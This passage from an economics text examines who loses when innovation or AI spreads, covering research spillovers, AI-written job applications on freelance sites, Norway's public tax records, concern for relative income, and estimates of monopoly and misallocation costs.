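Aghion and Howitt also identified an opposing force, which gives firms a reason to do too little research. Later inventors build on the new drug, but its maker earns nothing from their improvements. Theory alone doesn't determine which force is stronger.

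Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tried to measure both in 2013, using data on American companies from 1981 to 2001. A firm may learn from another firm's research and also lose customers because of it, so they needed a way to separate the two effects. They measured how close each pair of firms was in technology, from the fields in which they held patents, and how close they were as competitors, from the products they sold. If a and b are two firms' shares in each field, their closeness is

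Σ ab ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²).

This measure equals 1 if the firms' shares are identical and 0 if they have no field in common. Suppose one firm has 80% of its patents in chips and 20% in software, and another has 60% and 40%. Their closeness in technology is 0.94. If the first sells only computers and the second sells only chips, their closeness as competitors is 0. The first firm should then learn something from the second's research without losing any customers to it.

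For each company, the three economists calculated two totals of other firms' research spending, one giving more weight to firms with similar technology and the other to firms with similar products. When the technology-weighted total rose by 10%, the company's market value rose by about 4%, and it became more productive and obtained more patents. When the product-weighted total rose by 10%, its market value fell by just under 1%, with no clear change in productivity or patents. We would expect this if firms learn from others working on similar technology and lose sales to others selling similar products. A boom in an industry could have raised both research and share prices, so the economists also used changes in research tax credits, which affected some firms more than others, and found the same pattern.

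On these averages, a company whose neighbours in both senses did 10% more research came out about 3% ahead. Like the baker near the new railway, a firm can lose through the market and still gain overall. But companies that sold similar products using different technology had little to learn from their rivals' research and could still lose customers.

### When the knowledge itself is unwelcome

To find out whether a loss comes from knowledge or from something attached to it, we can imagine the same knowledge published on different terms. If Anthropic had published its report jointly with the Copenhagen group and named Mestre as the first to see the repeats, every biologist could use the enzymes just as freely, and most of his loss would disappear, because his complaint is about credit.

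The maker of the old drug, by contrast, would lose its customers even if everyone credited it with inventing the drug on which the new one improved. Its loss comes through the market, as the boat builder's did, and somebody could in principle compensate the company without reducing what patients learn about the better drug. AlphaFold could harm a firm in the same way if the firm had been selling predictions that biologists can now get for free.

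The mathematicians' losses are harder to separate from the knowledge itself. If OpenAI gave a young mathematician full credit for a theorem she had nearly proved, her career might be safe, but she would still have lost the chance to prove it herself. The Indian Express reports that the Association for Human Mathematics wants a science centred on human understanding. Someone with that preference can be worse off because the answer exists. She could refuse to read the proof, but the problem would still be solved. Under a unanimity rule, her objection alone could block even a free and correct proof.

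## Job applications written with AI

Only one person can fill a job, whereas any number of people can use a proof. Suppose a hundred equally good applicants compete for ten jobs, so each has a 10% chance. If twenty of them use a new AI tool that doubles their chances, they get four jobs on average instead of two. That leaves six jobs instead of eight for the other eighty, whose chances fall to 7.5%. If all hundred use the tool, each has a 10% chance again.

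Like a stronger bargaining agent, AI help with job applications is a positional good. It can still produce a gain if it saves applicants time, helps employers find people who do the work better, or leads employers to fill posts they would otherwise have left empty. The best evidence comes from websites where employers hire freelancers for short jobs, because these sites record who applied, who got the work and whether the employer was satisfied.

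### A spelling checker for newcomers

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment, run in the summer of 2021, with 480,948 people who were joining one of these sites. A random half had software that marked mistakes in spelling, grammar and style while they wrote their profile, which serves as a résumé. It suggested corrections but did not write the text for them, which language models can now do.

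About 195,000 people completed a profile and got the site's approval. Of those without the software, 3.1% found work in their first month, compared with 3.3% of those with it, an increase of 8% (margin of error from 3% to 13%). People with the software did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so employers must have been responding to the profiles.

Better writing may have made it easier for employers to see what an applicant could do. Alternatively, employers may have taken good writing as a sign of ability, and the software let weaker applicants imitate it. In that case, employers should have been disappointed with the people they hired. The private ratings they gave after each job suggest they were not, averaging 8.84 out of 10 for both groups.

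The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because only about one in fourteen of the people hired with the software would not have been hired without it. If employers had rated these extra hires one point lower than the rest, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.07, which is within the margin of error. Van Inwegen and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a much smaller difference, but that seems optimistic.

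The size of the effect on hiring is also a little surprising, because the software raised the share of correctly spelled words by only 0.09 percentage points, or about one word in every sixteen résumés. It also reduced other mistakes and helped the worst spellers most, but the true effect on hiring may be nearer to 3% than to 8%.

### Counting the people who lost out

An 8% increase would mean that about 240 people found work because of the software. The experiment can't show whether employers created 240 extra jobs or gave these people jobs that others would have had. If some of those others were newcomers without the software, the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because each job they lost widens the gap between the groups. Van Inwegen and colleagues expect that few people lost work this way. They add that such losses might be welcome if they fell on established freelancers, since newcomers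 find it hard to get started. That may be good policy, but the established freelancers would still be worse off.

Measuring such losses requires a different experiment. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied a programme that helped young, educated people in France to find jobs. For each of 235 local labour markets, such as cities, the economists drew lots to decide what share of eligible job seekers would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. They then drew lots again to choose the individuals.

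Suppose that 40% of job seekers find a stable job in towns where nobody gets help. In towns where half get help, 44% of those with help find one and 37% of those without. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters which groups a study compares. Comparing neighbours within a town suggests that the programme raises a person's chances by 7 percentage points. Comparing both groups with the towns that had no programme shows that people with help gained 4 points and people without it lost 3, so the average for the whole town rose by only half a point.

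In the real experiment, people offered help were significantly more likely to have a stable job after eight months. But Crépon and colleagues found that these gains did not last and came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no help. The losses were worst where people competed mainly with other educated workers, and where jobs were scarce. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

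Freelance websites probably resemble the places where jobs were scarce, since dozens of people often apply for each job. The French programme helped people search for jobs, so we can't apply its results directly to a spelling checker. But those results are a good reason not to count the 240 newcomers' jobs as 240 additional jobs.

### Why a letter was worth writing

A tool that writes the whole application can also remove information that employers used. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how people can show their ability by doing something that less able people would find harder.

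Suppose two people apply for a job that is worth $100 to whoever gets it. One of them is more capable, and her work would be worth $40 more to the employer than the other applicant's. Writing a letter tailored to the job costs her $10 worth of effort. It would cost him $60, because he would need much longer to understand the task. If only one of them sends a tailored letter, the employer hires that person. Otherwise, the employer tosses a coin.

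She writes the letter, because it raises her chance from a half to a certainty. He doesn't, because a letter would raise his chance from zero to a half, which is worth $50, and cost him $60. The employer can therefore identify the abler applicant even if her letter contains no useful facts. Once AI can write a tailored letter for nothing, both applicants send one and the employer has to toss the coin:

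| Benefit in dollars | Letters take effort | AI writes the letters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler applicant | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| Other applicant | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Employer (extra value of the work) | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| **Total** | **130** | **120** | **−10** |

The other applicant gains $50, of which $40 comes from the abler applicant and $10 is the value of effort that is no longer needed. The employer loses more than $10, so total losses exceed total gains.

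Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect in about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, one of the largest of these websites. Applicants there name a price and write a short letter. The economists had a language model grade the letters from 0 to 18, mainly by how closely each one fitted the job. They estimated effort from the time between opening the advertisement and applying.

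Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants spent only about a minute and a half on a cover letter, but employers could learn a lot from it. Hired applicants who had spent longer on their letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering their price by $26.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes application letters with one click. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. By 2024, a letter one standard deviation better helped an applicant only as much as lowering their price by $15, and a high score no longer predicted that the job would go well.

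This is compatible with the satisfied employers of 2021 because the two studies concern different kinds of writing. A freelancer can correct a résumé once and use it for every job, while a tailored letter takes effort each time. Galdin and Silbert found that employers had paid for tailoring, but found no sign that they had paid for general qualities such as correct English. A spelling checker could therefore make résumés clearer without removing the information that mattered most to employers.

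### Which freelancers lose

AI also changed how quickly people could code and what employers wanted to buy, so a comparison of hiring before and after ChatGPT would mix several effects. Galdin and Silbert isolated the loss of letters with a model of the market as it was before:

1. They estimated from the records how an applicant's chance of getting a job depended on price and effort.
2. They assumed that applicants had chosen both sensibly, and worked out what costs and abilities would explain those choices. A person who took more trouble over letters must have found them easier to write, which the model treats as a sign of ability.
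3. They calculated what employers could infer about ability from a letter, and how much they were willing to pay for it.
4. They removed the letters and let applicants choose new prices. Employers now saw only the price and facts such as an applicant's country and reputation on the site.

The table shows how much more or less often employers hired people in the simulated market without letters. An applicant's costs determine the lowest price they could accept.

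| | Everyone in the group | Fifth with the lowest costs | Fifth with the highest costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −19% | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +14% | +39% |

Able freelancers with high costs lose most because they had relied on cover letters to justify their prices. Abler freelancers tend to have somewhat higher costs, so employers hire fewer of them when they have to choose by price. An applicant's record on the site helps employers little, since country, reputation and the other facts they can see there account for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

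In the simulation, wages fall by 5%, and freelancers as a group lose 4% of their gains from the market, even after counting the effort they save on letters. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower wages make up for less able workers. Total gains from the market fall by about 1%. The main effect is therefore to change who gets the work and on what terms, with only a small overall loss.

Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that able workers were bound to lose in their model, so the simulation is evidence only of how much they lose, and only if the model is right. If some able programmers never bothered with letters, the model would classify them as less able. Galdin and Silbert also assume that letters become useless, though real employers were still willing to pay something for a good one. The average winning price on the site did fall after ChatGPT's release, from $113 to $108, which is close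 to the simulated 5% fall, but AI may also have lowered prices by making the coding itself easier.

### How employers responded

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com over the five months after the letter-writing tool appeared. Their data covered 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured how closely a letter was tailored to a job by how many important words it shared with the advertisement.

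Employers often start a private conversation with a few applicants before choosing one. After the tool became available, the link between a tailored letter and getting such a conversation weakened by 52%. Employers who had hired before reacted more strongly, perhaps because they noticed how much the letters had changed.

Some people lost out without using the tool. For letters written without it, the link between tailoring and a conversation weakened by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. A freelancer who still wrote every letter herself was making the same effort as before for a smaller advantage, because employers could not be sure that the work was hers. (Some of these letters may have come from ChatGPT, which the site's records would not show.)

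Employers relied more on reputation instead. The link between an applicant's record on the site and getting a conversation with an employer became 22% stronger. This favours established freelancers over newcomers, while van Inwegen and colleagues hoped a spelling checker would do the opposite. A newcomer who could once make up for having no reviews by writing a thoughtful letter now has fewer ways to stand out.

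Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled, the share that freelancers completed, or freelancers' earnings. People with access to the tool may have had 5% more conversations with employers, but this result is not robust. If it is real and some of the extra conversations led to work, that work would probably otherwise have gone to other applicants, since employers did not fill more jobs.

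Markets without public reviews may adapt less easily. Employers have no track record to check when someone applies for a first job, and neither do colleges that select students by their essays. Cui and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Bo Cowgill, Pablo Hernández-Lagos and Nataliya Langburd Wright, which showed that generative AI can make it harder to select applicants accurately.

Effort may still have some value, even in letters that AI drafted. Freelancers sent more than three quarters of the letters written with the tool within a minute of clicking its button. When the same person spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. People probably take more trouble over jobs that suit them, so the extra minutes may not have caused all of the difference.

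### Does AI save applicants time?

Time saved on letters would be a gain, since an applicant can finish sooner without anyone else losing. But people who can apply more quickly may apply more often. On Freelancer.com, the coding jobs that Galdin and Silbert studied drew an average of 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Applicants together spent roughly 43 minutes on each job before, at about 1.5 minutes per application, and 68 minutes afterwards, at about 1.1 minutes per application, though still only one person got the work. Employers also had more to read, and seriously considered about 17 applications per job instead of 12.

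We can't attribute the whole increase to AI, because the site may have attracted more freelancers for other reasons. Cui and colleagues found no large rise in applications after the site's own tool appeared, perhaps because the site limits how many each person can send. At the time, a free member could apply for 6 jobs a month, and someone paying about $9 could apply for 100. LinkedIn, where applying costs much less, reported 45% more applications in 2025 than a year earlier, and many people suspect AI is the reason.

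AI agents that apply without supervision could increase the number of applications much further. If each person sensibly has an agent apply to many jobs, the result is the congestion that Shahidi and colleagues warn about. This is a coordination failure, because if all applicants held back, they would have the same chances with less effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to respond by making it harder again to apply or by checking that a human wrote each application.

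A monthly limit on applications seems better than a return to laborious letters. Someone who can send only six has to choose carefully, so each application shows interest without wasting anyone's time. The limit doesn't reveal much about ability, though, and selling larger allowances favors people who can pay.

Employers who use AI to write job advertisements may not hire more people either. Cui and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Emma Wiles and John Horton in which employers who had AI help posted more advertisements but made no more hires.

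### Saying which job you want

AI could benefit applicants without taking work from others if it helped them explain what kind of work they want. Suppose two equally able programmers apply for the same two jobs, one in databases and the other in web design. They prefer different jobs, but the employers don't know this and choose at random. Half the time, both programmers end up in the job they like less. If their letters made their preferences clear, each would get the job they prefer, and neither would be worse off. The employers might gain too, if people work better at what they enjoy.

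Galdin and Silbert think AI could improve hiring in this way where jobs are easy to find. Where competition for jobs is fierce, applicants have a reason to tell every employer that they have always wanted to work there, and AI makes it easy to sound convincing.

In a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each applicant ranks the jobs and each employer ranks the applicants. Everyone applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and an employer can drop someone it was keeping if a better applicant arrives. When no rejected applicant has a job left to apply for, the provisional choices become final. Applicants can't get a better job by misstating their preferences, because applying to their favourite first doesn't harm their chances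 elsewhere.

Few job markets use this procedure, because hardly anyone has time to rank thousands of jobs. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI agents could learn what their users like and do the ranking for them. People would then be more likely to get jobs that suit them. But employers would still need some way to judge ability, and if a hundred people applied for ten posts, ninety would still not get one.

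## Norway's public tax records and the cost of knowing one's rank

An applicant who doesn't get a job loses pay as well as status, so it is hard to tell how much the lost status matters by itself. Norway came close to separating the two in the autumn of 2001, when websites began letting anyone look up anyone else's income. The websites didn't change anybody's pay, but they made it much easier for people to see how their income ranked.

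### Every neighbour's income online

Norwegian tax records have been public since the nineteenth century, but people used to have to visit the local tax office or get hold of a printed list to read them. In 2001 a newspaper put the records on a website that anyone could search by name, and others soon did the same. A later phone app ranked a user's Facebook friends by income.

Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to study how this affected richer and poorer Norwegians. Richer people were happier than poorer people both before and after 2001, so he tested whether the gap had changed. He also compared people who were likely to have internet access, and so could use the websites, with people who were not. He estimates that the websites widened the happiness gap by 29% and the life satisfaction gap by 21%.

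The comparison with people who had little internet access helps rule out causes that affected the whole country, such as a recession. It is less able to rule out causes that mainly affected internet users, who were younger and better educated than other Norwegians.

We also can't tell from a wider gap whose happiness changed. Suppose richer people scored 10 points above poorer people on a happiness scale, and the gap then grew to 12.9. The poorer might have lost 2.9 points, the richer might have gained 2.9, or both groups' scores might have changed. If the richer gained and the poorer stayed the same, the websites were a gain without losers. Average happiness changes from year to year for many reasons, so a change in the gap is much easier to measure than how much either group gained or lost.

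The websites brought at least one other gain. The economists Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen estimated in 2015 that business owners reported about 3% more income where the websites had made the records much easier to see. That benefits honest taxpayers, though presumably not the business owners who had been hiding income.

### Salaries at the University of California

An experiment in California gives better evidence of who loses. In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper opened a website where anyone could look up the pay of state employees, including university staff. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the site. A few days later they surveyed all employees at those campuses about their jobs.

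The email raised the share of people who had used the website from 19% to nearly 50%. At the Los Angeles campus, where the economists asked what people had looked up, 87% of the new users had checked the pay of colleagues in their own department.

Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their work and pay, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Most of the harm fell on the lowest-paid quarter of each department. Employees above the median were no happier than before. These figures average over everyone who got the email, including many whom it did not prompt to visit the website. If the email had no effect on those people, its effect on those it did prompt to visit was about 3.6 times as large.

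Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and those who had received the email were less likely to answer. The email also mentioned pay inequality, which might have annoyed badly paid staff whatever they found on the website. To check this, the economists sent other employees in Los Angeles a similar email about a website that listed only the pay of top administrators. This email reduced the number of answers just as much, but had no significant effect on how satisfied low-paid staff were or whether they planned to leave. Low-paid staff who received the original email were therefore probably less satisfied because they learned what their colleagues earned.

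Among the employees, then, the website seems to have made some worse off and none better off. Card and colleagues infer that employers have a strong incentive to keep pay secret. About a third of American companies had contracts that forbade staff to discuss it. Under a unanimity rule, badly paid employees could veto disclosure to protect their own feelings, and their employer would not have to explain why it paid them so little.

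### Did they learn their rank or their prospects?

People might react to colleagues' salaries without caring about rank. Suppose a laboratory technician earns $50,000 and learns that others in her department earn $60,000. If pay rises with experience, she can expect to earn more later, while her best-paid colleague learns that his pay is unlikely to rise much further. If people cared only about their future pay, disclosure would please the low-paid and disappoint the high-paid.

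Card and colleagues found that seeing coworkers' salaries made low-paid employees less satisfied but didn't affect high-paid ones, so they think people care about relative pay itself. An employee's rank in the department predicted the reaction better than the size of the pay gap did. When they included both measures in the same model, the pay gap no longer had a significant effect.

The technician could still be thinking about her prospects if the news about them is bad. She might conclude that her manager thinks less of her than of her colleagues, or that she will have to fight for a rise that others got without asking. Or she might look for a new job because she now knows she could earn more, and end up better off. Card and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, because they measured people's satisfaction and plans but not their career expectations. Two to three years later, employees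 in the lowest-paid quarter who had received the email were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, though this may be chance. If they left for better pay, some people who seemed worse off in 2008 had gained by 2011.

In Norway people could look up neighbours and brothers-in-law, whose incomes reveal little about one's own career prospects, so learning about those prospects is a less likely explanation there. Perez-Truglia found signs that some of the effect, though probably not all of it, came from people changing their beliefs about their own income rank. Some of the rest may have come from how others treated them. A man who never visited the websites might still be respected less by neighbours who had looked him up.

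Both studies measured happiness or satisfaction, not preferences, so neither shows that people would rather not have known. Many of the Californian staff looked up their colleagues' pay as soon as they heard they could. A student can be upset by an exam result and still be glad to know it. A badly paid Norwegian, however, could choose whether to look up other people's incomes but not whether they looked up his.

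### What a neighbour's raise costs

Concern for relative income can turn even a raise that takes nothing from anybody into a change with losers. Suppose a person's well-being is

ln(own income) − a × ln(average income).

The logarithm, ln, means that every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. The number a measures how much the average matters. If a is 0, people care only about their own income. If a is 1, they care only about their income relative to the average.

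Two people have 100 each, and the first then rises to 150. If the second stays at 100, the average rises to 125 and the second is worse off unless a is 0. To be as well off as before, the second needs an income y for which

ln y − a × ln((150 + y) ÷ 2) = ln 100 − a × ln 100.

With a = 0.5, y is about 115, so the second person needs about 15 more. With a = 1, y is 150, so both people have 150 and neither is better off than when both had 100.

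The first person could also pay the second out of the raise. That takes less money, because the payment does not push up the average:

| a | Extra income the second needs from outside | Payment from the first that would be enough | What the first person's gain is then worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The last column gives the raise that would please the first person equally if the average had stayed at 100.

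When a is 1, no change in incomes can be a gain without losers, even if the economy grows tenfold. Each person's well-being depends on their income divided by the average. For two people these ratios always add up to 2, so one can rise only if the other falls. The same is true if people care only about rank, because nobody can move up without passing somebody else.

### How strongly people care

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two societies with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 and others would earn $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. About half chose the society in which they were poorer but ahead. In the formula above, someone makes that choice if

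a × ln(200 ÷ 25) > ln(100 ÷ 50),

which means that a is more than 1/3. If half the respondents are above that value and half below, a typical person's a is about 1/3, and the neighbour of someone whose income rises from 100 to 150 needs about 9 more.

Francisco Alpizar and colleagues, in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, note that this result fits the estimates from a 2002 study by Olof Johansson-Stenman and others. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared most about relative standing when asked about their own attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least when asked about holidays. When Alpizar's group asked students in Costa Rica similar questions, relative position mattered somewhat even for holidays, and the absolute amount mattered even for cars and houses.

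All these answers are about imaginary societies. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that they depend on how researchers set up the survey and on how much the respondents know, and that real choices show an interest in real income. Part of this criticism is convincing. The Harvard respondents didn't actually give up $50,000, and a person who pictures neighbours earning $200,000 may also picture expensive houses, whatever the question says about prices. But most real choices are poor evidence against a concern for position. Someone who takes a better-paid job gains both income and rank, so we can't tell which she wanted. Migration from a poor country to a rich one is more informative because many migrants earn more but rank lower, though they may still compare themselves with people at home.

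Other economists have avoided hypothetical questions by asking people how happy they are. In a 2005 study of Americans, Luttmer found that people with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more. The effect was roughly as large as that of a similar fall in their own income, which would put a near 1. He thinks this is most likely because people care about how much they consume compared with others. But people choose where to live, and those who settle among richer neighbours may differ in other ways. A Dutch lottery avoided this problem by making some households richer at random. Peter Kuhn and colleagues found in 2011 that the winners' neighbours were no less happy afterwards. People may mind a neighbour's lottery win less than a promotion, though, because a win doesn't suggest that the neighbour is more capable.

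The evidence on rank alone is also mixed. A 2014 study by Ilyana Kuziemko and others suggested that people particularly dislike being last. Martinangeli and Windsteiger repeated the experiment and found no such aversion, though a modified version gave some evidence that people care about rank.

Most people probably care about position to some degree, and more when they compare themselves with colleagues than with strangers. If a were 1 for everyone, it would be hard to explain why Kuhn's lottery neighbours did not mind. If a is a third or a half, growth still brings large gains, but the neighbour who gets nothing loses.

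### Is envy a reason to object?

An optimist might answer that these losses should not count. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended preference-based utilitarianism, took this view in 1977. He thought that morality should satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* returns to this distinction between actual and informed preferences. But better information does not always remove envy and may even create it, as it seems to have done in California. Harsanyi therefore excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice separately. He thought that morality rests on goodwill towards others, so a person's hostile preferences should not count, although their other preferences count as much as anyone's.

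The philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering" preferences in 1986. A society can remove some preferences before it counts the rest, instead of accepting every preference and then using rights to block the worst results. Goodin argued that we respect people's preferences because we respect people, and that this gives us no reason to respect a wish to see others do badly.

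Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, would ignore people's concerns about the welfare of others when those concerns do not affect their own happiness, but he would count any happiness or distress the concerns cause. He would therefore dismiss the objection of a fanatic who calmly prefers that heretics suffer somewhere far away, but not that of a Norwegian whom the tax websites have made miserable, which Harsanyi would dismiss if the misery was only envy.

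Even Harsanyi's exclusion would leave some positional losses. Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that many of them involve "large and tangible economic costs" as well as bad feelings. When richer parents bid up the price of houses near the best schools, other families must pay more or accept a worse school, even if they envy nobody. Frank would tax this spending, treating it like pollution.

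### Whether a sceptic can leave envy out

Removing envy is a value judgement, which a utilitarian can make openly. But a sceptic who chose the unanimity rule to avoid such judgements has given up the usual reasons for this one. Harsanyi's claim that morality rests on goodwill is the sort of claim this sceptic doubts. Ng points out that if my preferences include your welfare, adding up everyone's preferences counts your welfare more than once. This does not help the sceptic either, because a unanimity rule does not add up preferences.

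Applying the exclusion would require someone to decide which complaints were legitimate. When the technician resents her colleague's higher salary, she may be envious, or she may think it unfair that he earns more for the same work. Card and colleagues' measure of satisfaction included a question about whether people thought their pay was fair. People whose complaints were excluded would not have agreed to that decision.

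One answer is that envious people may exclude their envy themselves. Many would rather not be envious, so a rule that ignores their envy doesn't overrule their considered view. Goodin thought that public debate encourages this, because people are reluctant to defend a spiteful demand in front of others. Norway later provided some indirect evidence. In 2014 the authorities began to let people see who had looked up their tax records, and searches fell by roughly nine tenths. Apparently most searchers did not want to be seen searching. However, they may have been embarrassed by curiosity more than by envy, and a fanatic who is proud of his opinions would state them to anybody.

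Another possibility is that people would agree unanimously, before they know who will get ahead, to disregard envy later. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of the two people with 100 rises to 150. Before the toss, the expected change in well-being for each is

½ × ln 1.5 − a × ln 1.25,

which is positive if a is below about 0.91. With a = 0.5, both would vote for the coin toss, and both would want to stop the loser from vetoing the winner's raise. With a = 1, both would vote against it. For most plausible values of a, then, people who care about position have a selfish reason to give up the veto that their envy would provide.

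This agreement requires that people not know how the coin will land. A 60-year-old man with a low income can be fairly sure he won't be the one who rises, so he can refuse, as the type O patient could refuse list exchange.

A sceptic can also reply that counting envy is no more neutral than ignoring it. If envy counts, each person gets a veto over other people's lives, even in matters that many would call private, which is the conflict with personal liberty that Sen found. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1977 to counting what people want for others alongside what they want for themselves, because a person's share would then depend partly on how much others respected or despised them. His objection is even stronger when one person's contempt is enough to block a change. Any version of the unanimity rule must specify whose objections count and what they may be about. The sceptic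 can choose a version without claiming that it is morally correct, just as people choose which side of the road to drive on.

This seems the best of the three answers, but it has a drawback. The envious person loses something by the choice, unlike drivers, who hardly care which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same one. So the sceptic can no longer say that she permits only what everybody accepts. She still avoids having to compare one person's lost income with another's better health, which was the main reason the rule appealed to her.

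She could give up even less by excluding only objections that no payment would satisfy, such as those of a fanatic, and letting everyone else keep their veto. Payment can offset ordinary envy. In the example with a = 0.5, the first person can buy the second's consent for 12 out of a raise of 50. But somebody would still have to find out each person's a, which is private information, and people who expect payment for their envy have a reason to exaggerate it.

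## How large the gains are in total, and whether losers can be paid

A neighbour who would give up his veto for 12 out of a raise of 50 is no obstacle if the 50 exists and somebody can get the 12 to him. Economists' estimates of the gains that whole economies miss range from a tenth of 1% of national income to several times what a poor country now produces. These are all net figures, which either subtract losers' losses from winners' gains or leave out transfers between people, so even a very large one doesn't show that nobody would lose.

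### What monopoly costs

The most famous small estimate is in Harberger (2009), in *Monopoly and Resource Allocation*, a reprint of an article from 1954. Arnold Harberger asked how much better off Americans would have been in the late 1920s if labour and capital had moved from manufacturing industries with low profits to those with high ones. An unusually profitable industry is probably charging too much and producing too little. For each of 73 industries, he calculated how far profits exceeded or fell short of the average return, as a share r of the industry's sales q. With an elasticity of demand k, the loss to society is

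½ × r² × q × k.

Harberger set k at 1. An industry whose prices are 10% too high then wastes only 0.5% of its sales, because the customers it drives away valued the product at slightly more than it cost to make. The national total came to $59 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of national income. Adjustments for flaws in the accounts raised it to just over a tenth of 1%. The part he could reasonably blame on monopoly was at most a thirteenth of 1%, or $1.40 per person in 1954 dollars, and he admitted that he was amazed.

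Harberger's figures also show why a small net loss can accompany large losses for some people. Tobacco companies earned $66 million a year more than the average return on their capital, and the associated waste was about $2.2 million. Lowering tobacco prices would have given smokers roughly $68 million and taken $66 million from the companies' owners. Harberger left such transfers to his "more metaphysically inclined colleagues". He also noted that his measure treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, a comparison between people that believers in unanimity reject.

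The main dispute is about k, the elasticity. A landlord's best mark-up is 1 divided by the elasticity. By the same rule, a monopolist whose best mark-up is 10% must face a k of about 10, which makes the waste 5% of sales instead of 0.5%. Keith Cowling and Dennis Mueller made this correction in 1978. Kamerschen's earlier doctoral thesis had estimated a separate elasticity for each industry, and its most complete calculation put the loss at roughly 6% of national income.

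Harberger also looked only at differences between industries. In 2020, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi used data on individual firms and let mark-ups build up along supply chains. They concluded that removing the mark-ups would raise American productivity by about 15 to 20%. The Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs* reviews industries that lost their protection from competitors, and reports that their plants then became more productive. Harberger's method could not detect that, since it takes each industry's costs as given. His estimate of a tenth of 1% is almost certainly too low, though the newer figures depend heavily on mark-ups that nobody can observe directly.

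### Factories, countries and research

Suppose one more worker adds $2,000 a year to the output of one factory and $5,000 to that of another in the same industry. Moving a worker from the first to the second adds $3,000 a year at no extra cost. In 2009 Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow measured such gaps using records of individual factories in China, India and the United States. They calculated that if the gaps had been no wider than in the United States, manufacturers could have produced 30 to 50% more in China and 40 to 60% more in India with the same labour and capital.

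Some of the gaps are probably errors in the data. In 2021, Klenow, Mark Bils and Cian Ruane corrected for such errors, which cut the possible gain by about a fifth in India and about 60% in the United States. John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker argued in 2014 that much of the difference in returns on capital would persist even in a well-run economy, because a factory can't install or sell machines every time demand changes. Calabresi would count that as another limit on what is feasible. The gain that remains is a net gain, so some people may still lose. For example, a less productive factory may survive on a cheap loan from a state bank, and its owner would lose from the reform.

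Mancur Olson's *Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk* (1996) challenged the idea behind Calabresi's argument. The title refers to an old joke in which an economist won't pick up a banknote because, if it were real, someone would already have taken it. Olson pointed out that people in the richest countries earned more than twenty times as much as people in the poorest. He considered whether a lack of knowledge, land, capital or capable people could explain the gap, and found each explanation too weak. The two parts of divided countries such as Korea had similar people but very different incomes, and migrants earned far more soon after moving to a rich country. He concluded that bad policies and institutions were leaving enormous gains unrealized.

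Olson may have underrated the role of workers' skills in income gaps. Lutz Hendricks and Todd Schoellman compared immigrants' pay before and after they moved to the United States, and found in 2018 that the country where people work accounts for about 40% of the income gap and their skills for the other 60%. On a logarithmic scale, 40% of a twentyfold gap is still a factor of about 3.3, which is a very large gain.

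In 2003, Daron Acemoglu offered a reason why large gains from reform go unclaimed. A ruler who gives up power in return for a pension cannot force the new government to pay it. He may therefore prefer to keep ruling a poor country, even if reform would make the country as a whole much richer.

The estimates for research are even larger. In 2020 Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers imagined the United States stopping all research for one year. The country would save about 2.7% of its national income that year, but incomes would be 1.8% lower than otherwise in every later year. If people discount the future at 5% a year, that permanent loss is worth 1.8 ÷ 0.05 = 36% of one year's income. Each dollar of research therefore returns 36 ÷ 2.7, or about $13.

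In this calculation, research causes all growth and its benefits arrive at once. If research causes only half of growth and the benefits take ten years to arrive, the return falls to about $4, close to the lowest figure Jones and Summers consider plausible. Counting better health and benefits to other countries can raise the return above $20. Jones and Summers use the growth of the whole economy, so their estimates already net out "business stealing" between firms. But $13 is an average, and the next dollar may return less. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that the growth each American researcher produces has been halving about every 13 years.

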